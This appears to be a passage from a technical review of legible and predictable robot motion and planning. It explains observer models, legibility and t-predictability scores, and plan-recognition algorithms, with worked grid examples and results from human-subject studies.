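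With 5 targets left there are 120 orders, but with 15 there are about 1.3 trillion. Fisac and colleagues therefore add up only the few with the lowest costs. A branch-and-bound search finds them by splitting the possible orders into groups and calculating a minimum cost for each group. If that minimum is higher than the costs of the best orders found so far, the search discards the group without examining its members.

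They compared this shortcut, apparently keeping just the two most efficient orders, with the exact sum on 270 random layouts. Both calculations gave the same best plan in 242 layouts for an observer who sees one target, and in 263 for an observer who sees two. Where they disagreed, the shortcut's plan scored 99% of the best possible on average and 89.5% in the worst case.

This is strong evidence that the shortcut works in this task, but the task suits it well. The layouts were small, with five or six targets, and the robot only had to find the best plan for one known goal. An observer comparing goals has to divide one shortened sum by another for each goal, so leaving out plans can make the result too high or too low.

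At the junction, keeping only the best plan in each sum gives A a probability of 0.5, as before. Keeping the best two makes the calculation for A exact, because A has only two routes. For B, the observer keeps two of the four routes from J and two of the five from S, so the step to J looks certain if the goal is B. The probability of A falls to 0.42, which is further from the exact value of 0.477 than 0.5 was. It stays at 0.42 until the observer keeps all five routes.

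Planners that return the k best plans for any planning problem extend the idea to tasks other than visiting targets. Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea (2016), in *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited*, compared ways of recognising plans and concluded that generating a set of high-quality plans is preferable in most kinds of problem. A set of plans lets the observer predict both the agent's goal and how the agent will reach it. Sohrabi and colleagues also extended the approach to handle missing or mistaken observations, so one faulty sensor reading need not rule out the right goal.

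The number of plans to keep depends on how many are nearly as good as the best. If a goal has 3,003 optimal routes and the observer keeps only ten of them, those ten may be small variations on one path that all begin the same way. The observer could then miss most of the good ways to begin.

### Agents that plan only a few steps ahead

The shortcuts so far assume that the agent chooses among complete plans, even if it sometimes picks a poor one. But people often plan a little, act and then plan again. They may go back for something they forgot, or make a mistake that makes their goal impossible to reach.

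Zhi-Xuan and colleagues study this with a maze similar to Ying and colleagues' gem puzzle, but with three gems and keys that each open only one door. In one example, an agent that wants the blue gem spends its first key on a door that brings it closer, without noticing that it needed two other keys first. No plan containing this action can reach the blue gem, so Ramírez and Geffner's formula would give the agent's true goal a likelihood of zero.

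In the model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the agent searches for a plan until it reaches a limit on how many states it may examine. The limit is random and averages 38 states under the main settings. The search is partly random but tends to explore states that seem to lie on an efficient route to the goal. When the search stops, the agent follows the partial plan it has found. It searches again only when it reaches the end of that plan or something unexpected happens.

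The observer's program, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a set of hypotheses about the agent's goal and current partial plan. It works as follows:

1. The program draws a goal for each hypothesis from the prior. The plans start out empty and the hypotheses have equal weights.
2. When a new observation arrives, the program checks whether a few hypotheses hold most of the weight. If so, it draws a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights, so improbable hypotheses mostly disappear.
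3. It can then try to improve the new set. It may replace a goal with one that seems close to the agent's current state, or plan again from around the point where the hypothesis and the agent parted ways. A standard rule, called Metropolis–Hastings, decides whether to accept each change, so that the set still follows the probabilities in the model.
4. The program moves every hypothesis forward by one step. If the hypothetical plan already covers the current state, this takes almost no work. If not, the program runs the agent's limited search to extend the plan.
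5. It multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the new observation if that hypothesis were true.
6. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight that belongs to hypotheses with that goal.

The program saves time by never solving the whole problem for any goal. It extends a plan only when the agent has acted long enough to reach the end of it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with a softmax observer much like the one in the maze studies. That observer needs costs for every state, and in most of the problems the standard calculation did not finish. They therefore tried two shortened versions. One updated states chosen at random, while the other was given the states the agent would visit, which no real observer could know in advance. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when the agent was halfway through its actions, and the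 average time each method took per step.

| Problem | Goals | Plan search | Softmax, random states | Softmax, advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 56%, 2.6 s | 42%, 0.2 s | 44%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 60%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 84%, 4.2 s | 49%, 64 s | 80%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on servers | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

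In the two problems where the softmax observer with random states did no better than chance, its calculation had not produced usable costs. These results therefore show that the plan search can handle much larger problems, but not that its model of the agent is better. In the taxi problem, which has only 125 states, the ordinary calculation worked. Three quarters of the way through, the softmax observer was right 92% of the time and the plan search 67%.

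A small pilot study provides more direct evidence about the model. Eight people watched ten paths through the maze of gems, six of which were wasteful or failed, and judged the agent's goal every six steps. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the plan search and 0.51 with the softmax observer that had advance knowledge. In one path, the agent first seemed to want the yellow gem, then went back for a second key, which it needed for the blue one. People and the plan search both switched to blue, but the softmax observer still favoured yellow because it treats undoing an earlier move as a fairly ordinary mistake.

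Sampling gives an answer that varies from run to run. If an observer at the junction draws 10 complete plans for each goal by the exponential rule and counts how many go through J, on average about 7 of the plans for A and 8 of those for B will do so. But the resulting probability of A will typically be off by about 0.06, which is more than the error of 0.023 from Dragan and Srinivasa's formula. Drawing more plans shrinks the sampling error, though it would take almost 400 per goal to bring it down to 0.01. The formula's error comes from counting four routes as one, so more computation doesn't reduce it.

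The observer also has to guess how the agent searches. In the main tests, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the wasteful paths with the same model and settings that the observer assumed, and 10 hypotheses per goal were enough without the third step. They then tried other kinds of agent. Three quarters of the way through paths from five people, the program ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time with the blocks. When its assumptions were correct, the figures were 73% and 87%, so the mismatch did no visible harm in the maze but some with the blocks. The program did worst, at 43%, with simulated agents that judged their distance from the goal in the blocks problem only by counting its unmet conditions. These agents behave so erratically that any observer would have some difficulty inferring their goals.

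## How does a robot make its goal clear early?

FFRR and RRFF both take the hand on the small table to the green object in four moves, but an observer can tell where the hand is going much sooner from RRFF. A robot that can estimate what an observer would believe after each move can choose the plan that reveals its goal earliest. Dragan and Srinivasa treat this as an optimisation problem, in which the robot scores each possible movement by the beliefs it would produce and looks for the one with the highest score.

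### The legibility score

The score is an average, over the whole movement, of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | prefix up to time t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The function f(t) sets how much each moment counts. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the weight falls steadily to zero. Early moments count most because any movement makes its goal obvious by the time the hand arrives. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1.

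For a plan made of separate moves, the integrals become sums. The table below compares the two plans for the green object, using the cheapest-completion approximation with β = 1.

| Moves made | Weight | Probability of green, FFRR | Probability of green, RRFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Legibility score | | 0.56 | 0.93 |

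RRFF is more legible and just as efficient, because several routes on a grid tie for most efficient. A real robot arm moving through open space usually has only one most efficient route, so it has to give up some efficiency to be more legible.

### Why the hand swings wide

Suppose the hand can slide over the table in any direction, and the observer expects it to minimise its squared speed over the whole movement. The cheapest path is then a straight line at constant speed. If the cost-to-go is half the squared distance to an object, and the two objects are equally likely at first, most of the terms cancel and leave

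ln(P(green) / P(red)) = (current position − start) · (green − red)

The dot stands for the product of two vectors. The result depends only on how far the hand has moved in the direction from the red object to the green one. On the small table, that direction is to the right and the objects are 3 squares apart, so each square the hand moves to the right adds 3 to the logarithm, and moving forward adds nothing.

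A quarter of the way along the straight path to the green object, the hand has moved half a square to the right, and the probability that green is the goal is 0.82. If the hand had moved a whole square to the right by then, the probability would be 0.95. The most legible path therefore bends to the right early and comes back to the object later.

Dragan and Srinivasa's program finds such a path by starting with the most efficient one, represented as a list of points. It calculates how a small shift of each point would change the score, moves the points in the direction that raises it, and repeats. The program has no rule about exaggeration, one of the classic principles of animation, so the wide swing comes from the scoring formula alone.

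The surroundings affect how far the hand has to swing. If the objects are closer together, each square to the right gives less evidence about the goal, so the hand must swing further to make the goal equally clear. A shorter reach also needs relatively more exaggeration. If three objects stand in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, the direct path is the most legible, because a swing to either side would suggest a neighbour. When the cost function also penalises coming close to obstacles, the program may move the hand much closer to an obstacle than people expect, to get away from the wrong object.

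*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to explain why legibility can conflict with predictability. Predictable motion maximises P(trajectory | goal), while legible motion maximises P(goal | trajectory). The same motion does both if an efficient path to the true goal would be very unlikely for any other goal. If the efficient paths to two goals start alike, the robot can become more legible by choosing a path that is somewhat unlikely for its own goal but far less likely for the other.

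### Testing the conflict with three characters

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa tested in 2013 whether people see the difference between predictable and legible motion. They filmed a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a person, each reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. They made one predictable and one legible video of each character, and cropped out the person's head so that viewers could not follow the gaze.

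The researchers recruited 432 people online. Some drew the path they expected, then rated from 1 to 7 how well a video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a correct one scored more the earlier it came.

The legible paths scored 6.75 on average and the predictable ones 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference was statistically significant, but the kind of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores. The effect was also weaker for the human character. Viewers of the legible human reach were usually right but answered later, perhaps because people have firm expectations about how other people move.

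The predictable paths matched expectations better for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One expected HERB to move one joint at a time. Another thought its hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. So the path the researchers had calculated as most efficient was not what viewers considered efficient for this robot.

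### How much exaggeration is too much?

With the formula for the open table, the program can always improve the score by swinging the hand wider. When the hand is level with the green object, 2 squares to the right, the probability of green is 0.998, and moving one square past it raises the probability to 0.9999. On the grid, swinging wider stops helping once the hand is level with the green object, because another move to the right adds the same cost for both goals.

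A person watching a hand fly past both objects would probably not keep growing more certain that it was reaching for the green one. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set a fixed limit on the path's cost as the observer sees it. The program improves the score as before until the path reaches the limit, then makes only changes that keep the cost within it.

An experiment to find a suitable cost limit used seven videos of a dot heading for one of two goals. One showed the lowest-cost path, and the others used cost limits of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Each participant watched one slow video and stopped it when they felt confident of the goal, which gave 297 usable responses. All the paths with a limit of 20 or more were significantly more legible than the lowest-cost path, and average legibility was highest at 40.

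The researchers had expected it to fall at high limits, but it did not fall significantly. This may be because the test gave little information about what people believed in the middle. The individual answers showed that at a limit of 320, most people answered near the beginning and the rest waited until the end.

In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of a movement, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. Confidence in wrong guesses was counted as negative. The resulting scores were higher with a limit of 40 than with a limit of 320 or with the most efficient path. At 320, people also believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal. The formula leaves out that answer, but an observer with an unknown model (M0) could give it.

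These results support having a limit, but the value of 40 depends on the distances and units of cost in that scene, so a designer cannot reuse it elsewhere. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning the limit from each user or setting it by how ambiguous the scene is. More recent systems make the amount of exaggeration adjustable. *Legibility Diffuser*, for example, uses a diffusion model, which generates a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises *Legibility Diffuser* for ignoring how ambiguous the surroundings are and leaving people to set the amount of exaggeration by hand.

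### Working with a robot instead of watching one

People watching a video have no task of their own, and they may judge a robot differently when it is in the room. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, ran the same experiments online and in person and found that a mobile robot's signals were notably less legible in person, especially when it used only lights. The experiments compared signalling methods rather than path shapes, but the drop in legibility is a reason to be cautious about video results.

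Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested legible motion in a shared task in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015). Eighteen people prepared tea orders with a robot called HERB. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect ingredients from bins of the same colour. The main test was the third of four orders, when the two remaining cups stood close together and far from the robot.

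Each participant worked with three kinds of motion, which all lasted the same time. Functional motion reached the cup without hitting anything but could twist about on the way. Predictable motion took an efficient path, and legible motion maximised the legibility score. The table gives the main comparisons.

| Measure | Functional and predictable | Predictable and legible |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the participant knew the cup | Predictable significantly shorter | Legible 33% shorter (p = 0.01) |
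| Time to finish the order | Predictable significantly shorter | Legible slightly shorter, not significant (p = 0.27) |
| Ratings of fluency, trust and comfort | Predictable significantly higher | Legible mostly higher, not significant |

Seventeen of the 18 participants identified the cup sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 12 preferred legible motion overall. Legible motion saved less time on the whole task than on identifying the cup, because some participants guessed correctly and then looked back at the robot to check. It had no advantage for the first order, when the cups were far apart.

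The comparison with functional motion exaggerates how bad ordinary robot motion is. The functional planner is partly random, and the researchers chose the least legible of a small set of its paths. Some participants thought the robot was searching for a cup or trying to trick them. The comparison between predictable and legible motion does not have this problem.

Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as *more* predictable, although it was less efficient. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people came to see whatever helped them coordinate as the natural way to move. They showed 16 other people the same motions online, without the task, and about 70% of the choices favoured the predictable motion as closer to what they had expected. When users say whether a robot's motion was predictable, they may therefore be describing how easy the robot was to work with.

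### Which goal does the person need to know?

In all of these experiments, the observer needed to know which object the robot would reach. Someone who meets a robot in a corridor already knows roughly where it is going and needs to know which side it will pass on.

Goyal and colleagues tested this difference with 45 people, who walked back and forth along a hallway two metres wide while a robot came towards them. One version of the robot made its destination legible, three made their passing side legible in different ways, and a fifth ignored legibility. For each encounter, they measured how many seconds before their closest point the person and robot were already on course to pass at a comfortable distance. This averaged 0.08 seconds for the robot with a legible destination, 0.28 for the one that ignored legibility, and 1.16 to 1.63 for the three that showed their passing side.

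Making the destination legible could not help much, because the efficient path to the end of a corridor already shows where the robot is going. Participants also rated this version less competent than the two that chose a passing side in response to the person's movement.

The robots that showed a passing side also did more of the avoiding, which may explain part of their advantage. The researchers also chose the timing measure after collecting the data. Avoidance is less likely to be the whole explanation, though, because a version that picked its side at random and kept to it, often against the usual convention, still resolved encounters earlier than the robots that showed no side.

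In a second study, 45 other people listened to a recording and answered questions about it as they walked. Their ratings no longer differed between the robots. The participants still settled on a safe course earlier with the two legible robots, so some of the benefit seems to remain when people pay less attention. The researchers found no evidence for their prediction that distraction would make legibility more useful.

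A robot that helps someone steer an arm may have no goal of its own and instead guess which object the user wants. The user needs to know what the robot has guessed, so *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies legibility to the robot's belief about the user's goal. The robot's movement shows which goal it has inferred, and the amount of control it takes over shows how confident it is.

### From arm movements to task plans

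A robot that builds or delivers things can also reveal its goal by the order of its actions. *Action Selection for Transparent Planning* (MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that wants to spell BASH with lettered blocks, while an observer thinks it might be spelling HABS. The most efficient plans for both words begin by moving the H onto the table, so an efficient robot would not reveal its goal at first. The robot in the paper instead picks up the S, which is a good first move only for BASH, and then spells ASH on top of the B. This makes the goal clear very quickly, although the robot still has to rearrange the blocks to finish the word.

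To plan this way, the program treats the observer's beliefs as part of the situation that its actions change. It looks for actions that would lead the observer to consider the true goal more probable than the others, using a plan-recognition program to calculate how each action would change the observer's beliefs. The robot may move away from its physical goal in the process.

MacNally and colleagues tried three plan-recognition programs as stand-ins for the observer. One used Ramírez and Geffner's strict test for optimal plans, and another used their later formula based on cost differences. The third counted how many of a goal's landmarks the observed actions covered. A landmark is something every plan for the goal must include. Across these observers, the team's planner conveyed its goal faster than planners that only pursued the goal.

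*Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2020) extends legible planning to actions with uncertain outcomes. It balances legibility against the agent's reward, because maximising one can reduce the other. A follow-up, *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021), reports initial evidence that people interpret the resulting behaviour better.

### Observers who miss part of the plan

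An observer may not see every action, or may not be able to tell some of them apart. For example, someone in the next room might hear whether the hand on the small table moves forward or sideways, but not whether it moves left or right. One of the three optimal plans for the red object starts with a sideways move, as do three of the six for the green one, so after hearing that move the strict observer's probability of green rises only to 0.60. If the second move is also sideways, only RRFF fits, and the observer is certain of green. An observer who could see the table would have been certain after the first move.

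*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning method that Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati developed in 2019. The observer receives a signal from each action, and different actions may produce the same signal. A cooperative robot chooses a plan whose signals fit at most a certain number of goals, while a robot hiding its goal chooses one whose signals fit at least a certain number.

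Yammanuru and colleagues plan a robot's movements for several observers at once, each of whom can see only part of the area. Their score counts only what each observer sees, so the robot spends more time in view of those it wants to inform. It can stay out of an unfriendly observer's sight or head for a decoy goal while in view. In some layouts, the decoy works better than hiding.

*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) combines limited observation with planning under uncertainty. In its grid worlds, planning that accounted for the observer produced significantly more legible plans than planning that did not. The observer is a mathematical model both here and in the work of Yammanuru and colleagues.

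### Averaging over every prefix

Persiani and Hellström had adapted the legibility score to ordinary planning programs by 2021. Persiani's doctoral thesis, *Expressing and Recognizing Intentions* (2022), lists their paper as accepted for a 2021 workshop.

Their score looks at the plan after its first action, its first two actions and so on. For each prefix it compares the observer's beliefs with complete certainty about the true goal, and the score for the plan is a weighted average of these comparisons:

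legibility(plan) = Σ wᵢ × legibility(first i actions)

The weights add up to one. A designer can give more weight to early prefixes, as Dragan and Srinivasa do, but all prefixes had equal weight in the tests.

Their observer model uses the same two costs as Masters and Sardina's formula, but divides the optimal cost by the cost with the observed actions instead of subtracting. The same waste therefore counts for less in a long plan. Two wasted moves give a ratio of 0.67 if the plan needs 4 moves and 0.95 if it needs 40.

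Adding an action to a plan can make it more or less legible, so a program that always extends the most legible partial plan may miss the best complete one. Persiani and Hellström therefore use a planner that returns many different plans for the true goal, up to 200 in their tests. Their program translates each plan into the observer's model of the robot, calculates its legibility, subtracts γ times its cost, and keeps the plan with the highest score.

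They tested this on nine kinds of problem, with one true goal among four candidates. The table gives results for some of them when the observer sees every action. Each figure is the chosen plan's legibility or cost divided by that of the lowest-cost plan.

| Problem | Legibility, no penalty | Cost, no penalty | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Cost, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering packages | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
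| Arranging blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Running a ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Preparing a meal | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Campus activities | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Moving through a grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Attacks on servers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the campus problems, a plan with a 10% higher cost was noticeably more legible. In the server problems, no plan was more legible than the lowest-cost one. The very long plans in the block and package problems contain loops of actions that keep raising the legibility score, much as a robot arm can keep raising its score by swinging wider. A small penalty removed most of this excess cost, though the block plans still had two and a half times the minimum cost. With a penalty of 0.1, the program chose plans that were barely more legible than the lowest-cost ones.

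The researchers also simulated observers who missed some actions or details. When 80% of this information was missing, the legibility gain for packages fell from 3.08 to 1.15, but for attacks on servers it rose from 1.00 to 1.16. They conclude that it is hard to predict how much legibility a robot can gain.

These figures also don't measure how well people infer the robot's goal, because the same observer model chose the plans and scored them. Persiani and Hellström leave tests with people to future work. The score depends on the logarithm of the true goal's probability, so doubling the score does not make an observer twice as likely to guess correctly.

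### Does the robot know what people expect?

A robot can aim for legibility only if its model of the observer is roughly right, but HERB's viewers disagreed on what an efficient reach would look like. If the robot assumes the wrong cost function for the observer, a detour meant to indicate one object may look clumsy or suggest another object. Dragan and Srinivasa list finding this cost function first among the challenges for more complex robots.

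For robots that people expect to move like humans, research on animation and human movement can suggest a reasonable cost function. The observer can also demonstrate how they think the robot should move, and the robot can learn a cost function that explains the demonstrations. This is difficult for an arm with many joints because the number of possible movements is enormous.

People can also get used to how a robot moves. In preliminary tests, Dragan and Srinivasa found that seeing examples helped people predict motion that minimised squared speed, but helped much less with less natural motion. They therefore suggest that the robot and the person may both have to learn.

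The robot may also not need an exact cost function. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that a poor estimate could still produce legible motion if its errors have little effect on which goal seems more likely. On the small table, for instance, an estimate that is two units too high for every route to either object would leave the observer's beliefs unchanged. A much smaller error could still make the motion less legible if it affected the routes to only one object.

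More recent systems try to learn legible motion from data instead of using a hand-written cost function. The data must still reflect how people interpret the robot. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a system that can vary its motion smoothly from ambiguous to very clear, and at its clearest it matches the best earlier methods. The system was tested only on simulated reaching, with no human observers.

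## How does a robot make the rest of its plan easy to foresee?

When a household robot picks up a knife, the person cooking with it may want to know what the knife is for. Once they know the robot is going to slice vegetables, they still need to know the order in which it will slice them, so that they can wash the next one in time and keep their hands clear. Fisac and colleagues use this example to distinguish legibility, which helps an observer infer the goal, from their own aim, which is to help an observer who already knows the goal foresee how the robot will reach it.

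An observer who knows the robot's goal tries to predict which way the robot will complete its plan, while one who is still inferring the goal adds up the probabilities of all the completions that reach each possible goal, since it doesn't matter which one the robot will choose.

### The cost of the opening cancels

A plan's t-predictability is the probability that an observer who has seen its first t actions gives to the actions that actually follow. Under the exponential rule, this is

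P(rest | first t actions, G) = exp(−β × (cost so far + cost of the rest)) / Σ exp(−β × (cost so far + cost of completion))

The sum runs over all completions from the state s that the robot has reached. They all follow the same opening, so the factor exp(−β × cost so far) appears in every term and cancels:

P(rest | first t actions, G) = exp(−β × cost of the rest) / Z_G(s)

A t-predictable planner looks for the plan with the highest t-predictability score. If t is zero, the observer has seen no actions, and the best plan is the most efficient one, which is also the most predictable in Dragan and Srinivasa's sense. If t is larger, the efficiency of the first t actions does not affect the score, so the robot can start with actions that look odd or wasteful, as long as they leave only one good way to finish.

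An observer who knows that the goal is A can be certain of the rest of the route once the agent reaches J, because only one route leads from J to A. If the goal is B, four routes of equal cost lead on from J, so each has a probability of 0.25. A 1-predictable robot heading for B would therefore avoid J and take the other route, whose remaining steps the observer can predict with certainty. All five routes to B have a cost of 5, but under the formula the robot would still choose this one if its cost were 10.

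A legible robot has a fixed goal to convey, whereas a t-predictable robot can also choose an ending that is easier to convey. In one layout from Fisac and colleagues, a robot must visit five targets. The shortest path starts with target 5, which makes target 4 the obvious next stop but leaves the order of the other three unclear. If the robot starts with target 1 instead, people can be fairly sure it will continue with 2, 3, 4 and 5.

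### Guessing the order of the targets

Fisac and colleagues tested the idea online with 242 people, of whom 200 passed the attention checks. Each participant saw a robot visit zero, one or two of five or six targets, then clicked on the rest in the order they expected. The number of visits shown stayed the same for each participant. Everyone saw three robots in different colours. One took the shortest path, one used 1-predictable plans and one used 2-predictable plans.

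| Targets shown | Robot with the most accurate predictions | Robot participants preferred during the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shortest path | Shortest path |
| 1 | 1-predictable | 1-predictable |
| 2 | 2-predictable, but not significantly ahead of 1-predictable | No significant difference between 1- and 2-predictable |

Participants' predictions were most accurate when the planner's t matched the number of targets shown. The model's probability for the correct order correlated at 0.87 with the share of participants who guessed it, even though the researchers had set β to 1 in advance instead of fitting it. Part of this correlation may come from the number of targets shown. With five targets, there are 120 possible orders at the start and only 6 after two visits, so almost any model would predict better guesses later.

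The study probably overstates how much a robot would gain in an ordinary layout. Fisac and colleagues started with 270 random layouts, kept only those where the three robots would take different paths, and then chose 15 where their model predicted clear gains.

Some participants who had seen two targets found the 2-predictable robot easy to predict, but others called it "misleading" or complained of its "weird starting points". Those who had seen fewer targets were harsher, and one suspected the robot of trying to trick them. These complaints follow from the formula, because the planner optimises only what comes after the first two moves and ignores how those two moves look. The shortest-path robot also annoyed people once they had seen it move. One participant wondered whether it was the most efficient of the three and they weren't smart enough to see why.

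Fisac and colleagues suggest optimising a weighted combination of several values of t. Sreedharan and colleagues write such a combination as a penalty,

Σ αᵢ × (1 − P(rest | first i actions))

where the weights αᵢ set how much each moment counts. Suppose the route to B that avoids J has a cost of 10. Before the agent moves, an observer with β = 1 gives that route a probability of only 0.002 and each route through J 0.25. After the first step, the probability of the rest is 1 on the long route and still 0.25 through J. The robot would then go through J only if the moment before it moves had more than about three quarters of the weight. No experiment has established what the weights should be, and they probably depend on when people in a given task have to commit themselves.

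### A shared task on the laboratory floor

For a second study, Fisac and colleagues recruited 14 people from the Berkeley community. An autonomous robot drove to five power sources, projected as circles on the floor, and shut them down one by one. After the third, security sensors switched on around those that remained. Participants used a phone to steer a small toy robot, which had to jam the sensors at the third, fourth and fifth power sources before the autonomous robot got there. To do this reliably, they had to work out the order in advance.

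Each participant completed four trials with the shortest-path planner and four with the 1-predictable one. Participants succeeded more often with the 1-predictable robot (p < 0.001), jammed the sensors in the correct order more often (p < 0.01), and rated working with it 0.87 points higher on average. Twelve of the 14 preferred it.

This comparison is fairer than the online study because it included some layouts in which the shortest-path robot had been easier to predict. But 14 people is a small sample, and both studies used the same type of task, in which a robot visits a few targets in any order. In a kitchen or a factory, some steps must come before others, such as washing a vegetable before slicing it. These constraints might make the rest of a plan obvious even if the robot doesn't choose its first moves for that purpose. The participants also acted through a toy robot, so the study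 provides little evidence about people who share a workspace with a moving arm.

### Predicting one move at a time

When actions have random outcomes, an observer cannot foresee the whole trajectory, even if the plan is clear. In *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*, Lepers, Thomas and colleagues (2024) therefore have the observer predict only the next action or the next state. At every step, the observer picks the most likely one, breaking ties at random. The agent chooses its actions to minimise the expected number of wrong predictions. Scoring one step at a time also takes less computation than scoring whole trajectories, whose number grows exponentially with their length.

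Suppose the observer knows that the hand on the small table is heading for the green object. On the starting square, forward and right are equally good, so the observer guesses the next move wrong half the time. The same is true on every square until the hand reaches the object's row or column, where only one good move remains. FFRR and RRFF get there after two moves, so the observer makes one wrong guess on average. The other four optimal plans take three moves to get there, which leads to an average of 1.5 wrong guesses.

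In larger grid worlds, the same calculation produces agents that prefer long corridors to shorter routes through open rooms. When they have to cross a room, they head for the nearest wall that leads to the exit and follow it.

Lepers and colleagues tested these routes with 17 people, who watched an agent cross seven mazes and pressed an arrow key for each move they expected. One agent chose at random between equally good moves, one always broke ties the same way, and one chose its moves to be predictable. The table shows the average number of wrong guesses per participant.

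| | Random choice between ties | Same choice every time | Planned to be predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the model expected, all mazes | 28.5 | 24.0 | 13.8 |
| Actual errors, all mazes | 32.4 | 17.8 | 10.8 |
| Actual errors, largest maze | 13.3 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Average response time per move | 612 ms | 482 ms | 420 ms |

The predictable agent's routes were only 2% longer overall. Most of its advantage over the agent with fixed habits came from the largest maze, which had many small rooms. In the five simplest mazes, people made slightly fewer errors with the fixed-habit agent because they quickly learned its habits. The model did not predict this, because its observer never learns.

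Participants often said the predictable agent's first move was surprising, particularly in the largest maze, where they predicted this agent far better than the other agents. Nine of the 16 participants who gave a complete ranking still considered it the easiest to anticipate.

Minimising an observer's wrong guesses can also produce a robot that never reaches its goal. Lepers and colleagues describe an agent with two possible actions. One keeps it where it is, and the other has a one in ten chance of taking it to the goal. An observer who predicts the agent's next position should always guess that it will not move. Trying to reach the goal will cause one wrong guess, when the agent succeeds, whereas waiting forever causes none. Adding a small penalty for every step solves the problem.

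*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* describes a similar failure with an observer who cannot see most of a maze. The agent stays out of sight and keeps choosing "down", the move the observer predicts because they think it is somewhere else. When each move carries a penalty, the agent passes through one of the few visible squares early on, even though it then has to cross an open room. This lets the observer work out which of the hidden routes it is taking. In simulations where the observer predicted positions and later mistakes counted slightly less than earlier ones, an agent that planned for the observer caused about 2.5 wrong guesses, compared with 8.4 for one that took the route with the smallest total penalty.

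### Why a robot should prefer narrow passages

Fisac and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for continuous motion, where the sum over completions becomes an integral. Laplace's method approximates this integral from the cheapest remaining trajectory, whose cost is C*. If the robot takes that trajectory, its probability is

exp(−C*) / (exp(−C*) × constant / √|H|) ∝ √|H|

The costs again include β. Here they cancel and leave only the Hessian H, whereas a quadratic cost made H cancel and left only the costs when the observer was comparing goals. The rest of the path is easiest to foresee where the determinant of H is large, because any other way of finishing would be clearly worse. A robot that can go through either a narrow passage or a wide one should choose the narrow one, because its path can vary less there.

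In open space with a cost based on squared speed, the Hessian is the same wherever the robot is after a given time, so no first part of the plan makes the rest easier to predict than any other. The result matters only where obstacles or other constraints affect the cost.

Since C* cancels, a robot following the formula would go to a narrow passage at the far end of a building to avoid a wide one nearby. The formula also assumes that all good completions lie close to the best one. If a narrow passage leads to a fork, an observer may easily foresee the path up to the fork but have to guess which branch the robot will take. Fisac and colleagues derived the result but did not test it with people. The maze study offers some indirect support, since its predictable agent preferred corridors and people predicted it better. However, a person who meets a robot in a narrow passage may care more about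 having room to get past than about predicting its path.

### When the observer is also unsure of the goal

An observer who is considering several models of the robot has to average over them, using the formula of Baker and colleagues for predicting an agent's next actions, with models M in place of goals:

P(completion | prefix) = Σ P(completion | prefix, M) × P(M | prefix)

The weights P(M | prefix) are the observer's beliefs after seeing the prefix.

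After the robot steps to the junction J, the observer gives goal A a probability of 0.477. Only one route leads from J to A, so that route also has a probability of 0.477. Goal B has the remaining 0.523, split equally among its four routes, so each has a probability of 0.131.

The 2020 and 2021 papers by Sreedharan and colleagues both print this average with P(M) as the weight instead of P(M | prefix), although elsewhere in the papers P(M) is the observer's belief before seeing any behaviour. The printed formula would give the route to A a probability of 0.5 and each route to B 0.125. The error is small here only because the step to J is such weak evidence about the goal. If the route to B that avoids J had a cost of 2 instead of 5, the correct values would be 0.81 for the route to A and 0.05 for each route from J to B, but the printed formula would still give 0.5 and 0.125.

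This is probably a notation error, since the papers describe an observer who uses the prefix to update their beliefs about the models. It doesn't affect the link to t-predictability, which Sreedharan and colleagues derive for an observer with only one possible model. But a programmer who copied the formula would get an observer who uses the prefix to work out how the robot might continue, but not to update their beliefs about its goal.

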